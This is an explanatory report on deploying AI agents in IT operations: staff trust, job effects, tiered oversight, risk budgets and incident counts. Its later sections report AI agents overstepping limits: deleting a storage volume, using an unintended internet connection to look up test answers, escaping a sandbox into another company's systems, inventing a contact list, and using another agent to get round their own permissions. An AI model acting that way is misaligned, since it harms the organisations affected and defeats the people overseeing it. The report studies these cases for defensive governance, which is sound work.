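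The difference between leaders' and specialists' views is more useful to a company planning a rollout. Specialists favoured supervision more than leaders did and thought less of their company's data. Only 36% of specialists were highly confident in their company's AI governance, compared with 42% of all respondents. Specialists may be warier because they see faults that leaders don't, or because they have more to lose if the agent succeeds. The survey can't separate these explanations, so a manager would be unwise to assume the second.

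### Why each group uses or avoids an agent

An employee who files a request mostly wants to get back to work. Suppose the agent spends *a* minutes on her ticket and solves it with probability *s*. If it fails, she waits another *h* minutes for a technician. Trying the agent first takes a + (1 − s) × h minutes on average, so it saves her time if

s > a / h

If an agent takes ten minutes and a technician takes an hour (both numbers are illustrative), trying the agent first saves an employee time on average as long as it solves more than one in six tickets like hers. But if the agent asks her questions for 45 minutes before giving up, it has to solve more than three in four. A company can therefore make an agent more attractive by having it give up sooner, even if it then solves slightly fewer tickets.

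Employees need little training to use agents, but they do need some facts. IMDA advises companies to tell employees at the start of a conversation that they are dealing with an agent, what it is authorised to do and whom to contact if it goes wrong. Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, also gives users of its internal agents factsheets that list what each agent can't do. These lists save employees from wasting time asking for things the agents can't do.

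IT specialists judge an agent by whether it improves their own work, which depends on how skilled they already are. The best independent evidence comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support workers whose employer gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Workers with access resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers became faster and better, while the most experienced and most skilled gained a little speed and lost a little quality. Workers could ignore the suggestions, so the study doesn't show how they would treat an agent that acts by itself. But it does suggest that a senior engineer who finds an agent's suggestions useless may be right about her own work.

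Other specialists trust AI too readily. Ivanti, which sells IT management and security software, surveyed 1,500 IT professionals for a report covered in Help Net Security's *Most pros have seen AI hallucinations in IT operations* (2026). Of those surveyed, 68% had seen AI produce false output that could have affected operations. That total seems to combine the 52% whose team caught the errors in time and the 16% who saw errors reach live systems. Yet 49% of the most advanced users said they completely trusted AI output that influences IT decisions. Some of them may have learned where the AI is reliable, but complete trust is hard to justify when so many of their colleagues have seen it fail.

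Managers have a different problem, because they promise results that other people have to produce. IBM, another vendor, surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives. Two-thirds said they had to answer for AI systems they couldn't realistically supervise, and eight in ten had a mandate from the chief executive to transform their business, according to IT Pro's *CIOs and CTOs are making high-stakes decisions with incomplete information*. A manager in that position is tempted to report how many tickets the agent closed and leave out how many it closed wrongly. Preparing managers means agreeing, before the agent starts work, which error figures they will report, because at that point nobody has a bad result to hide.

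Few managers seem to have planned for how agents will affect their staff. *CIOs unprepared for agentic workforce shift* (Torres, 2026) reports a Gartner survey in which only 4% of technology leaders had plans to redesign roles for working with agents. Nearly 72% of IT organisations had created dedicated AI roles or teams, according to Ivanti (2026), but hiring AI specialists does not prepare the technicians who already work on the service desk.

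### Disuse and overreliance in ticket data

Staff can avoid an agent that would have done the job well (disuse) or trust one that does it badly (overreliance). Both can happen in the same company. For instance, its accountants might avoid an agent that resets passwords reliably, while its technicians accept the same agent's poor diagnoses of network faults. A campaign to "build trust in AI" would reduce disuse but make overreliance worse.

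Ticket data can reveal both failures, but someone has to look at individual tickets as well as the totals.

| What the tickets show | Sign of disuse | Sign of overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Reopened tickets | Employees reopen correctly solved tickets at once, to reach a person | Tickets come back days later because nobody checked that the repair had worked |
| Requests sent round the agent | Employees phone or message technicians about problems the agent handles well | Hardly anyone goes round the agent, even for problems it handles badly |
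| Manual rework | Technicians repeat the agent's diagnosis and end up with the same repair | Second-level engineers replace repairs that a technician accepted from the agent |

Rework is the most informative of these if the company records what the agent proposed as well as what the technician did. If the two match, the technician probably wasted her time, although some double-checking is useful while the agent is new. If they differ and her solution worked, she was right to reject the agent's proposal. A manager who sees only total rework hours can't tell these cases apart and may pressure the technicians who are catching errors.

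Ticket counts miss employees who ask a technician for help in the corridor and those who give up and live with a broken printer. If tickets fall by 30% after a company introduces an agent, employees may have fewer problems, or they may have stopped reporting them. The company can ask technicians to log informal requests for a week, and can phone 50 employees whose tickets the agent closed to ask whether the problem is gone. These checks take about a day of work and are far more reliable than the agent's closure rate.

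Employees who don't use an approved agent may be using a different AI instead. According to Help Net Security, Ivanti found that employees use unapproved AI tools to get round slow approval processes. These employees may be pasting confidential error logs into a public chatbot while appearing, from the ticket data alone, to have no IT problems.

### A rollout in seven steps

Consider a company that wants an agent to install approved programs on employees' laptops. It could introduce the agent in this order:

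1. Choose one task.
2. Involve the specialists in setting its limits.
3. Run the agent in suggestion mode.
4. Let a small group of employees use it.
5. Publish its errors.
6. Keep a route to a person.
7. Widen its use.

The first task given to an agent should be frequent and easy to check, and mistakes in it should do little harm. Installing a program from the company's approved list qualifies, because anyone can see whether the program opens. It also helps if technicians find the task tedious, since they are then less likely to resist handing it over.

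The specialists should help set the limits before anyone configures the agent. They know, for example, that a certain update breaks the accounting software and must not go out at the end of the month. Pat Casey, ServiceNow's chief technology officer, advises giving a help-desk AI the same privileges as a person in that job. A technician can often narrow these privileges further, because she knows which ones she never uses for installations. The system's owner still chooses the risk tier. But if the specialists find that their objections never change anything, they will stop raising them, and the company will lose an easy source of warnings.

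In suggestion mode, the agent proposes an action and a technician does the work. The company records the proposal, what the technician did and which was right. On a sample of tickets, technicians should write down their own diagnosis before they see the agent's. The company keeps the agent in suggestion mode for each task until the record justifies less oversight.

The agent then starts working for a small group of employees. IMDA suggests starting with trained or experienced users, who are more likely to notice a mistake and report it properly. However, these users write clearer requests than most people, so the agent will look better than it is. Before widening its use, the company should add some employees who write vague requests, such as "laptop broken, pls help".

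Publishing the agent's errors helps to correct both kinds of misplaced trust. A monthly notice might read: "The agent handled 412 installations in March. It installed the wrong version six times and closed three tickets even though the program didn't open." (These numbers are invented.) Employees who avoid the agent would learn that about 98% of installations went well, and technicians who never check its work would learn which errors to look for. A warning that "AI can make mistakes" gives them neither piece of information. In Ivanti's survey, more experienced users had seen more failures but also trusted AI more.

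Employees need a working way to reach a person from the first day they use the agent, although this matters most once many people use it. Thomas Squeo of Thoughtworks told IT Brew about one approach, in which the agent sends a case to a human queue when it isn't confident enough in its result. This doesn't catch mistakes the agent is confident about, so employees also need a button that sends the ticket to a technician, along with everything the agent has already tried. If they have to explain the whole problem twice, they are likely to bypass the agent next time.

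When the company widens the agent's use, it should change one thing at a time. IMDA names three things a company can expand gradually: the people who use the agent, the tools it can use and the systems it can reach. If a company adds 2,000 employees and a new tool in the same week, nobody will know which change caused a rise in reopened tickets.

### How GovTech introduced coding assistants

GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, followed a similar approach with AI coding agents, according to a case study IMDA published in May 2026. GovTech first tested the agents for known weaknesses, including false output and vulnerability to manipulation by attackers. It introduced Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode in October 2025 and added Claude Code in April 2026. The second phase was just beginning when the case study came out.

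| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Users | GovTech's own staff | Developers at other government agencies, then outside vendors and contractors |
| Connections to outside tools | None through MCP, a standard way of connecting agents to tools | Approved connections, for GovTech's developers first and later for the rest of government |
| Safeguards | Training, and only less critical systems with less access to data | Central logging and monitoring, plus a controlled route for MCP connections |

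GovTech built the safeguards for the second phase during the first, and had testers attack them before relying on them. Developers at other agencies also get the assistants, but GovTech's own developers are the first to connect them to other tools, starting with the design program Figma. Any problems with those connections should therefore affect the staff who have used the assistants longest.

GovTech changed several things that had proved awkward to use. Its original route for MCP connections required developers to set up complicated software on their own machines and host some of the infrastructure. Where possible, it replaced this with the sandboxes built into the coding tools and a gateway run by Cloudflare. Users can also choose to run an agent in their operating system's sandbox, where it can carry out some commands without constantly asking for approval. This reduces approval fatigue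 because the sandbox limits the damage a command can do, so fewer commands need approval.

These changes probably matter as much for safety as for convenience, because developers who find the approved route too slow will look for another one. Any IT department can make similar changes. It could watch five technicians use the approved process, note where they get frustrated, and fix those steps before adding more users.

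GovTech's experience is weaker evidence about whether staff will accept an agent. IMDA reports no figures for how many developers used the assistants, how often they rejected suggestions or how many errors got through. Developers also choose when to start a coding agent and can read its work, which an accountant with a broken laptop usually can't. And a coding assistant threatens a developer less than a service-desk agent threatens a first-level technician.

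### What happens to first-level support jobs

Vendors disagree about whether agents will eliminate support jobs. In IT Brew's *Ask AI, then IT*, Vedant Sampath, chief technology officer of the software company Nexthink, predicts that AI will initially "drastically reduce the size of the support desk", because fewer tickets will reach it and each person will be able to answer more. He suggests training staff to use AI so that they can move to other positions. By contrast, a chapter of Riverbed's *How Autonomous IT Transforms DEX* is titled "The Service Desk is Elevated, Not Eliminated".

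Riverbed's own survey is less clear-cut. When asked about 2028, 27% of respondents predicted that autonomous operations would significantly reduce service-desk activity, 35% expected the desk to shift from reacting to problems to preventing them, and 22% thought agents would free teams for more complex issues. These are predictions, mostly from people who do not work on the service desk.

Managers can easily overestimate how much work an agent removes. Suppose a desk has 20 technicians, each with six hours a day for tickets (all numbers are illustrative). It gets 240 routine tickets a day, which take ten minutes each, and 160 difficult ones, which take half an hour each. If an agent resolves every routine ticket, it handles 60% of the tickets but only a third of the work. The remaining 80 hours of work need 14 technicians, plus anyone who reviews the agent. If a manager cut 60% of the technicians,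 the remaining eight would have only 48 hours a day for that work, and many users who needed a person would not be able to reach one.

Employers still have a strong case for using the agent. It saves six salaries, employees get their programs in minutes, and few people want a career resetting passwords. Companies also struggle to find skilled staff, and 37% of Riverbed's respondents named skills gaps as a barrier to using AI more widely. Technicians who no longer handle routine tickets could fill some of those gaps if the company trains them.

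For the technicians, the same calculation means that six lose their jobs and the 14 who stay handle only difficult tickets all day, perhaps for the same pay. A survey by SolarWinds, which sells IT monitoring software, gives some support to the concern about harder work. APMdigest reports that 80% of the IT professionals surveyed agreed that their role was shifting from operating systems to orchestrating them, and that they described it as 41% more complex than two years earlier. It concludes that AI shifts workloads without reducing them.

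During the rollout, organisations also ask technicians to help build what may replace them. Service-desk agents learn from past tickets how to solve problems, so a technician who writes thorough notes makes the agent better at her job. If she expects to be dismissed once it is good enough, it is rational for her to write vague notes and find fault with every suggestion it makes. Managers who call this "resistance to change" and prescribe a workshop have misunderstood the problem, because she already understands the change and is responding to the threat to her job.

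An employer can change a technician's incentives only by making a commitment. It could promise that for two years it will not dismiss anyone because of the agent, and let the desk shrink as people leave. If a fifth of the technicians leave each year, the desk would go from 20 to 14 in a little over a year and a half. This delays the saving, and the best technicians may be the first to go, but an agent that learns from bad notes is worse. The company should also offer training during working hours, pay more for harder work, and agree not to use the agent's records to appraise individuals. If it already knows that it will cut jobs sooner, it should say so, because staff will find out anyway and will then disbelieve the published error figures too.

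### How junior staff learn the work

New technicians also learn by handling routine tickets. Someone who has fixed 200 ordinary VPN problems will recognise an unusual one. IMDA warns that staff may lose basic operational knowledge when agents take over entry-level tasks.

IMDA cites *Generative AI at Work* beside this warning, but the study's findings are more encouraging. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found signs that an AI assistant helped workers learn. When it broke down, workers who had used it were still more productive than before they got it.

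The result probably depends on the workers having read each customer's problem, seen the suggested reply and decided whether to send it. A junior technician learns nothing from a ticket that an agent closes without her, so suggestion mode is worth keeping for some tickets as training, long after the agent is reliable enough to work alone.

In the example above, the company could send a tenth of the routine tickets, or 24 a day, to junior staff. These would take four hours at a normal pace and perhaps eight for beginners. The junior staff could solve half of them with the agent's suggestions and half without, then compare their answers with the agent's. The company could also switch the agent off for one quiet morning every few months to find out which tasks staff no longer remember how to do.

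This costs about one extra salary, and a manager under pressure to show savings will be tempted to skip it. A few years later, when second-level engineers leave, the company would have too few first-level technicians to promote.

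## Where tiered oversight falls short

Tiered oversight can fail even with careful scoring, attentive reviewers and well-prepared staff. Organisations rate each kind of action separately and in advance, but actions that are harmless individually can cause harm in combination, and a rating can become outdated as the systems the agent works on change.

### Harmless actions that combine badly

Suppose a company's ordering system runs on ten servers and needs at least six at busy times. One agent installs updates by restarting three servers at a time, which leaves seven. Another saves money by switching off two servers that look idle, which leaves eight. An engineer can reverse either action in minutes, and customers wouldn't notice either one alone, so both seem to belong in a low or medium tier. If both agents act at once during a busy time, only five servers are left and customers can't place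 orders.

Checking each agent's list for dangerous pairs, as suggested earlier, would miss this pair because the two actions are on different agents' lists. Checking every combination across the company soon becomes impractical. A hundred actions form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and many of these are dangerous only at certain times. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework for evaluating companies' agents, treats uncontrolled combinations as a bigger problem for companies than false output.

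The company can instead check the state of the system immediately before each action. Sure would hold back a restart of a live system until checks on scope of impact and change control have passed. In the example, both agents would send their requests through one program that counts the running servers and refuses any request that would leave fewer than six. Nobody has to predict which agents will conflict. The program must handle one request at a time, though, or both agents could pass the check before either has acted. It also checks only the number of servers, so the last six could all be in a building about to lose power.

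### Many actions and shared faults

An agent that takes 50,000 actions a month with an error rate of 0.1% would make 50 errors a month. A tier reflects how bad one error would be, so it may not account for the combined effect of many small errors, which may be more than the service desk can repair.

The error budget that Telukunta and colleagues propose covers the total. They calculate it as

B = (1 − target success rate) × number of actions

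A 99.9% success target allows an agent 50 errors in 50,000 actions. If the agent's work doubles, the number of errors allowed also doubles, but the company has no additional technicians to fix them. A company should therefore also set a fixed monthly maximum number of errors.

The 50 errors may not be spread evenly over time either. Companies often run many copies of one agent, and Reid and colleagues warn that a single flaw then appears in all of them. A thousand copies could therefore make the same mistake on the same morning, which a thousand technicians are unlikely to do. Chen, Pham and McAlister, writing for the software vendor Elastic, describe a similar problem without AI. A script that restarts a failed service works well when one server fails, but if a bad setting makes every server fail at once, it can restart them all in a loop and bring down the whole platform.

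Running different models reduces this risk less than one might expect. Reid and colleagues cite a test of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

A limit on similar changes helps more, provided the company counts them across all copies of the agent. If each of 100 copies may restart five servers an hour, the company has allowed 500 restarts an hour. The company may also have to switch off every copy at once, so AWS advises companies to keep written procedures that staff have rehearsed and can carry out without the agents.

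### Long tasks

A task made up of steps rated low risk isn't necessarily low risk itself, because the chance of an error grows with the number of steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes n steps without an error with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete 20 steps without an error about 82% of the time, and 68 steps, the average in *Incident-Arena*, about 50% of the time. To complete 20 steps without an error 95% of the time, it would need to be about 99.7% reliable at each step.

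In practice, steps aren't independent. An agent may notice that a command has failed and try another, which makes the formula too pessimistic. But an early misdiagnosis can also make all the later steps wrong. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then worsen the damage by acting on it further. Reid and colleagues cite a study of agents that planned a task, carried it out and criticised the result. A flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

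*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) examines failures that become visible only across many actions. A person who watches closely enough to catch them gives up most of the benefit of an autonomous agent, while looser monitoring misses them. The paper proposes exercising control before and after the agent acts. In IT operations, an engineer could approve the agent's diagnosis and plan, then verify the result.

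Automated checks during a task also help. Suppose software checks the work after every five steps, and finds and repairs 90% of errors. Under the same assumptions, the success rate for 20 steps rises from 82% to 98%. This works only if the company can still undo the last five steps, so a check should always come just before an irreversible step. The software should also stop an agent that has tried, say, three repairs without improvement.

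### Ratings that go out of date

When a company adds a tool to an agent or replaces its model, AWS advises sending the change through a documented workflow that checks whether the agent still fits the company's processes, policies and legal duties. This doesn't help if the agent stays the same but the system it works on becomes more important, because no change to the agent triggers the check.

Restarting the reporting server was in the medium tier when only one team used it. If the finance department starts using the server's data to calculate everyone's pay, a badly timed restart could delay salaries across the company, even though nobody has changed the agent or its permissions. The person who rated the restart may not know that finance uses the server.

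The company can reduce this risk by linking its ratings to its inventory of systems. When another system starts to depend on the server, software raises the tier until the owner rescores the restart. But inventories miss informal connections, such as a spreadsheet somebody in finance set up, so ratings should also expire. If the owner hasn't confirmed a rating after six months, the agent needs approval for that action again, so a forgotten review delays work instead of exposing the company to a risk nobody has checked.

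### Teams that rate their own agents

A team that runs an agent benefits immediately from a lower risk rating because it waits for fewer approvals. Harm from a rating that is too low is rare and may fall on another department.

Ratings can fall without anyone lying. Suppose an agent can change settings on a login server that sales staff use every day and everyone else uses occasionally. If the team describes the scope of impact as "a department" instead of "the whole company", the score drops from 3 to 2, which can move the action from the high tier to the medium one. The next team then cites this decision as a precedent. Hardly anyone has a reason to ask for a higher rating, so most changes are downward. This is a prediction based on incentives, and the size of the effect is unknown.

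It helps if the system's owner sets the rating. It also helps if a risk officer countersigns it, as *Recursive Governance* requires. But the owner may also want the work done quickly, and the risk officer usually relies on the team's own description. A risk officer who never has to wait for an approval may also rate everything too high, which encourages teams to bypass the process.

A company can test for sliding by having a second team rescore a sample of actions each quarter without seeing the existing ratings. If the teams only disagree about hard cases, the differences should go in both directions. If the second team's score is higher in 15 of 16 disagreements, the original ratings may have slid, or the second team may be more cautious because it knows the systems less well. The company should compare the teams' written reasons before accusing anyone.

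### Work passed between agents

One agent can give another too little information. Suppose a monitoring agent asks a repair agent to restart a server but doesn't mention that a backup is running on it until 2 a.m. The repair agent's tier permits the restart, which ruins the backup. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from poor coordination, such as agents withholding information or failing to ask for clarification.

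One recommendation is that agents fill in a form with fixed fields instead of writing each other free text. A form for restarts could have a field for jobs running on the server. If that field were empty, the repair agent would stop and ask for the missing information.

An agent can also get around its own limits by asking another agent to act for it. Suppose an agent that only reads tickets asks an identity agent to give an employee access to the payroll system. If the identity agent assumes that somebody has already approved the request, it will grant access despite the first agent's low tier. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The system should pass the original request along with the task and check the employee's authority again before granting access.

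Agents can spread false information too. Reid and colleagues describe AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and files. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name, and the others took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. In IT operations, an agent might report a server that doesn't exist or a repair nobody made. Labelling each shared record with its author and evidence makes such false reports easier to spot.

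Telukunta and colleagues offer a way to think about how far an error spreads. Let k be the average number of further errors that each error triggers. If k is below 1, one initial error leads to an average of

1 / (1 − k)

errors in total. That is two errors when k is 0.5 and ten when k is 0.9. At 1 or above, the errors can keep multiplying. Telukunta and colleagues recommend keeping k below 1 even under the heaviest load. A company could estimate k by planting errors in a test copy of its systems, where all the agents run together. Testing the agents one at a time wouldn't reveal it.

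It can also be impossible to say which agent was at fault. When the two agents left the ordering system with five servers, each did what its team had asked. Reid and colleagues conclude that such harm can be attributed only to the agents as a group. The company should therefore name in advance one person responsible for the ordering system and every agent that may change it.

Many companies don't have this problem yet. Reid and colleagues spoke to some Australian and other industry representatives and found that organisations rarely connect agents on purpose. But employees' separate agents may already interact through shared documents, calendars and code.

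### Actions nobody listed

An agent is useful partly because it can choose how to reach a goal. Microsoft says its Azure SRE Agent, which repairs cloud systems, may respond to the same symptom by restarting a service in one case and adding capacity in another. A company that assigns a tier to "slow website" tickets therefore doesn't know which actions it has approved.

The agent may also take an action that nobody considered, as when PocketOS's agent deleted a storage volume to fix a login problem. TechTarget describes two more examples from tests of AI models in 2026. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 used an unintended internet connection to look up answers instead of solving the problem. Two OpenAI models, working on a cybersecurity challenge, used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of their sandbox and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. These were tests of very capable models,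 so they don't show how often an ordinary IT agent would do anything similar.

The company should block every action that isn't on the agent's list, and let the agent propose anything else to a person. Closing unneeded connections would have stopped Kimi K3. It might not have stopped OpenAI's models, which broke through the barrier itself, so the company also needs monitoring outside the sandbox.

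Some permitted tools also allow much more than they appear to. If an agent may create scheduled jobs, it can create one that deletes files overnight. The company should rate the risk of such a tool by the worst action it allows.

### Engin and Hand's argument against fixed categories

The responses so far keep the tiers and add checks around them. *Towards Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) argues that fixed categories are part of the problem. The same model can summarise an article or support a medical diagnosis, and its developer may update it after classification. People can also lose real influence while remaining formally in charge.

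They propose measuring three things continuously:

- **Decision authority:** who really makes the decisions
- **Process autonomy:** how far the system works without human intervention
- **Accountability:** how responsibility is divided, and whether people can trace and challenge a decision

An organisation would set thresholds on these scales and adjust them as evidence accumulates. Engin and Hand compare this to credit scoring, in which a bank can keep scoring borrowers while it raises or lowers the score needed for a loan. They also name some important thresholds, such as the point where people can no longer check every output and have to rely on samples.

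Engin and Hand's most useful idea for IT operations is that authority can shift from people to an agent without anyone changing a setting. Suppose a network manager rejected one in ten of an agent's firewall proposals last year and now approves them all. The agent is still in the prior-approval tier, but in practice it may be making the decisions. Engin and Hand suggest detecting this shift by tracking how often people override a system. But overrides can fall because the agent has improved or because the reviewer has become careless, so organisations also need to plant errors in the proposals and see whether the reviewer catches them.

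Other parts of the argument are weaker objections to the tiers described here. For example, a company that rates each action together with its target already takes a model's many uses into account. More seriously, none of the three scales measures how much damage an action could do. The autonomous log reader from the first example would score higher on autonomy than the closely supervised agent with administrator rights, although it could do less damage. An IT department using these scales would also have to rate the severity, reversibility and scope of an action's impact.

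Engin and Hand suggest keeping categories such as the EU AI Act's classes to set minimum requirements, and using continuous measurement to adjust oversight within each class. They also warn that rules that change too often would confuse people and overreact to noise. Their article is a theoretical commentary with no data, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet validated measures for the three scales. They regard this as a matter of refinement, but it leaves a company that has to decide about an agent next month without a usable scale.

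### Why companies should keep tiers

Measuring risk more finely doesn't remove the need for categories, because the agent must still either restart the server or wait. Any threshold on a continuous risk score sorts actions into those two categories.

Tiers are also easier to use than rules based on a score that changes by the minute. An engineer woken at 3 a.m. can remember that firewall changes need approval, and an auditor can list last month's firewall changes and check that each was approved. With a changing score, the auditor would have to reconstruct every input at the moment of each change. Staff would also find it harder to object to a bad rule, because they might never see the same one twice.

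*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) gives a more formal reason to keep some limits fixed. It uses 174 constructed cases to compare two rules for stopping a coding agent. One rule stops the agent if any warning sign is present. The other adds up the weights of the warning signs present and stops the agent if the total reaches a threshold.

Once he had tuned the weighted score with hindsight, it gave the same answer as the simple rule in every case. He then proved that, under certain conditions, the two rules are guaranteed to agree only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. Suppose a missing approval has a weight of 3, a missing backup has a weight of 1, and the threshold is 2. An agent with approval but no backup scores 1 and goes ahead. Lowering the threshold to 1 would stop it, but then any single warning sign would stop the agent, so the weights would no longer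 matter.

Averaging has the same weakness when a company first assigns its tiers. Zabolotnii's cases test the logic rather than live systems, but the proof doesn't depend on where the agent works.

### Recomputing tiers while the agent runs

A hybrid keeps the tiers but lets software move an action between them as conditions change. Surapani and colleagues propose a sensible version in which fixed rules enforce limits that nobody may cross, such as a ban on sending personal data outside the company without approval. For permitted actions, a risk score decides whether the agent needs extra approval or whether more detailed logging is enough. The score considers the action, its target, whether untrusted text may have influenced the agent, and whether the agent is behaving unusually.

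Fixed tiers ignore the combined damage from many small actions. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) limits that damage by treating risk as a budget that runs down. Before the agent acts, software works out how much of the budget the action would use, and the agent may go ahead only if enough is left. Suppose an agent has 100 points a night, a restart uses 10 and a firewall change uses 60 (the numbers are invented). After four restarts the agent can still change the firewall, but after a fifth the request goes to a person. This method depends on setting the points accurately, and a restart should use more of them when another agent has just switched off two servers.

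Telukunta and colleagues would also let an agent with plenty of error budget left take on more work alone. A careless audit could then lead to an agent getting more autonomy, because errors that nobody notices don't use up any budget.

OpsCairn's *Smarter Self-Healing* describes a simpler version in a commercial product. Repair procedures start under supervision, gain autonomy if they keep succeeding and lose it if they start to fail. OpsCairn is right to distrust a procedure with only three attempts, because even three successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%, at 95% confidence.

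Few of these ideas have had a serious test.

| Proposal | Evidence offered |
|---|---|
| Continuous measurement (Engin and Hand) | None; the article is theoretical |
| Fixed limits instead of a score (Zabolotnii) | A proof and 174 constructed cases |
| Autonomy tied to an error budget (Telukunta and colleagues) | The authors say they have run such mechanisms at a very large company, but their three studies cover past failures, available tools and public deployments, not the effect of the budget |
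| A price for each action (*Insuring Every Action*) | A protocol that others can test |
| Promotion by track record (OpsCairn) | The vendor's description, without results |

*CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk, also mentions a system by Pan and Hou that gives riskier tasks more review. It describes the system's balance between safety and efficiency as optimal, but doesn't mention a live deployment. None of this shows that recomputed tiers prevent more harm than fixed ones in a working IT department.

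Until somebody shows that software can safely lower an action's tier, it should only be able to raise the tier automatically. If it raises a tier by mistake, the company loses some time, and a person can lower the tier again after looking at the evidence. The raised tier should last for a fixed period, such as an hour, so that the tier doesn't change every few seconds.

During an outage, many warning signs appear together, so the software may send dozens of extra approval requests to engineers who are already overloaded. The company should exempt the few emergency repairs it has authorised in advance from these requests, and test the arrangement in a drill.

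### What incident counts can and cannot show

The best-known count of harm by agents comes from Cyera, which sells data-security software. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) collected 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, including incident-database entries, press reports and developers' posts. They used a series of prompts to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the data, select the relevant cases and sort them. Cyera's researchers then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 verified cases, including the 188 in the headline figure.

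Cyera defines the 188 cases in one place as those in which an autonomous system harmed an organisation without an outside attacker, and in another as those that directly involved companies' live systems. These groups probably overlap, but an agent can harm a company without touching a live system. Cyera also divides its incidents into three categories of 59, 22 and 137, which add up to 218 rather than 188. Some cases may be in more than one category, but Cyera doesn't explain the difference. It also doesn't report how often its researchers disagreed with the model or with each other.

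The examples also cast doubt on what the number measures. They include stranded robotaxis, a trading agent that lost 62% of its capital and a customer-service system whose records were publicly accessible. An IT manager can learn little from these about an agent that restarts servers. Several others rest on one user's complaint on GitHub. Cyera also states that PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, although Railway says it restored the data. Cyera repeats the account of two AI-related outages at AWS without mentioning Amazon's denial of the second.

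Raw database entries need even more caution. OECD's *Heightened Security Risks in AI Agent Adoption* (2025) is an entry in a public tracker of AI incidents and hazards. The entry is based on coverage of a survey by SailPoint, a security vendor, and according to the tracker, it reports no actual harm. Anyone who counted every entry as an incident would count this survey about risk as a case of harm.

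Cyera's total may also be far too low. Halamish and Tokarev point out that companies rarely disclose leaks or excessive permissions they have fixed, and may never notice some of them. If an internal agent gives the wrong employee access to a folder, the public is unlikely to hear about it.

Cyera's count of cases can't show how often agents cause harm, even if every case is real, because calculating a rate requires the total number of actions or deployments, which nobody knows. Cyera found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which it links to the spread of coding agents. If cases grew fivefold while the use of agents grew tenfold, the rate would have halved. More people may also have started reporting problems once the subject became popular.

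Telukunta and colleagues report that 82% of documented failures in live use involved more than one of the four layers in their framework, such as a single agent's error that then spread to others. This suggests that rating agents one at a time misses something important. But the figure covers only documented failures, and complicated failures may be more likely to be written up.

Incident collections are still useful for showing what can go wrong. Deleted data and code make up 65 of the 137 cases in Cyera's largest category, mostly involving coding agents that could act without confirmation. That is a good reason to test backups and restrict deletion, however often such incidents occur. To measure how often they occur, a company has to use its own logs, which record successful actions as well as failures.
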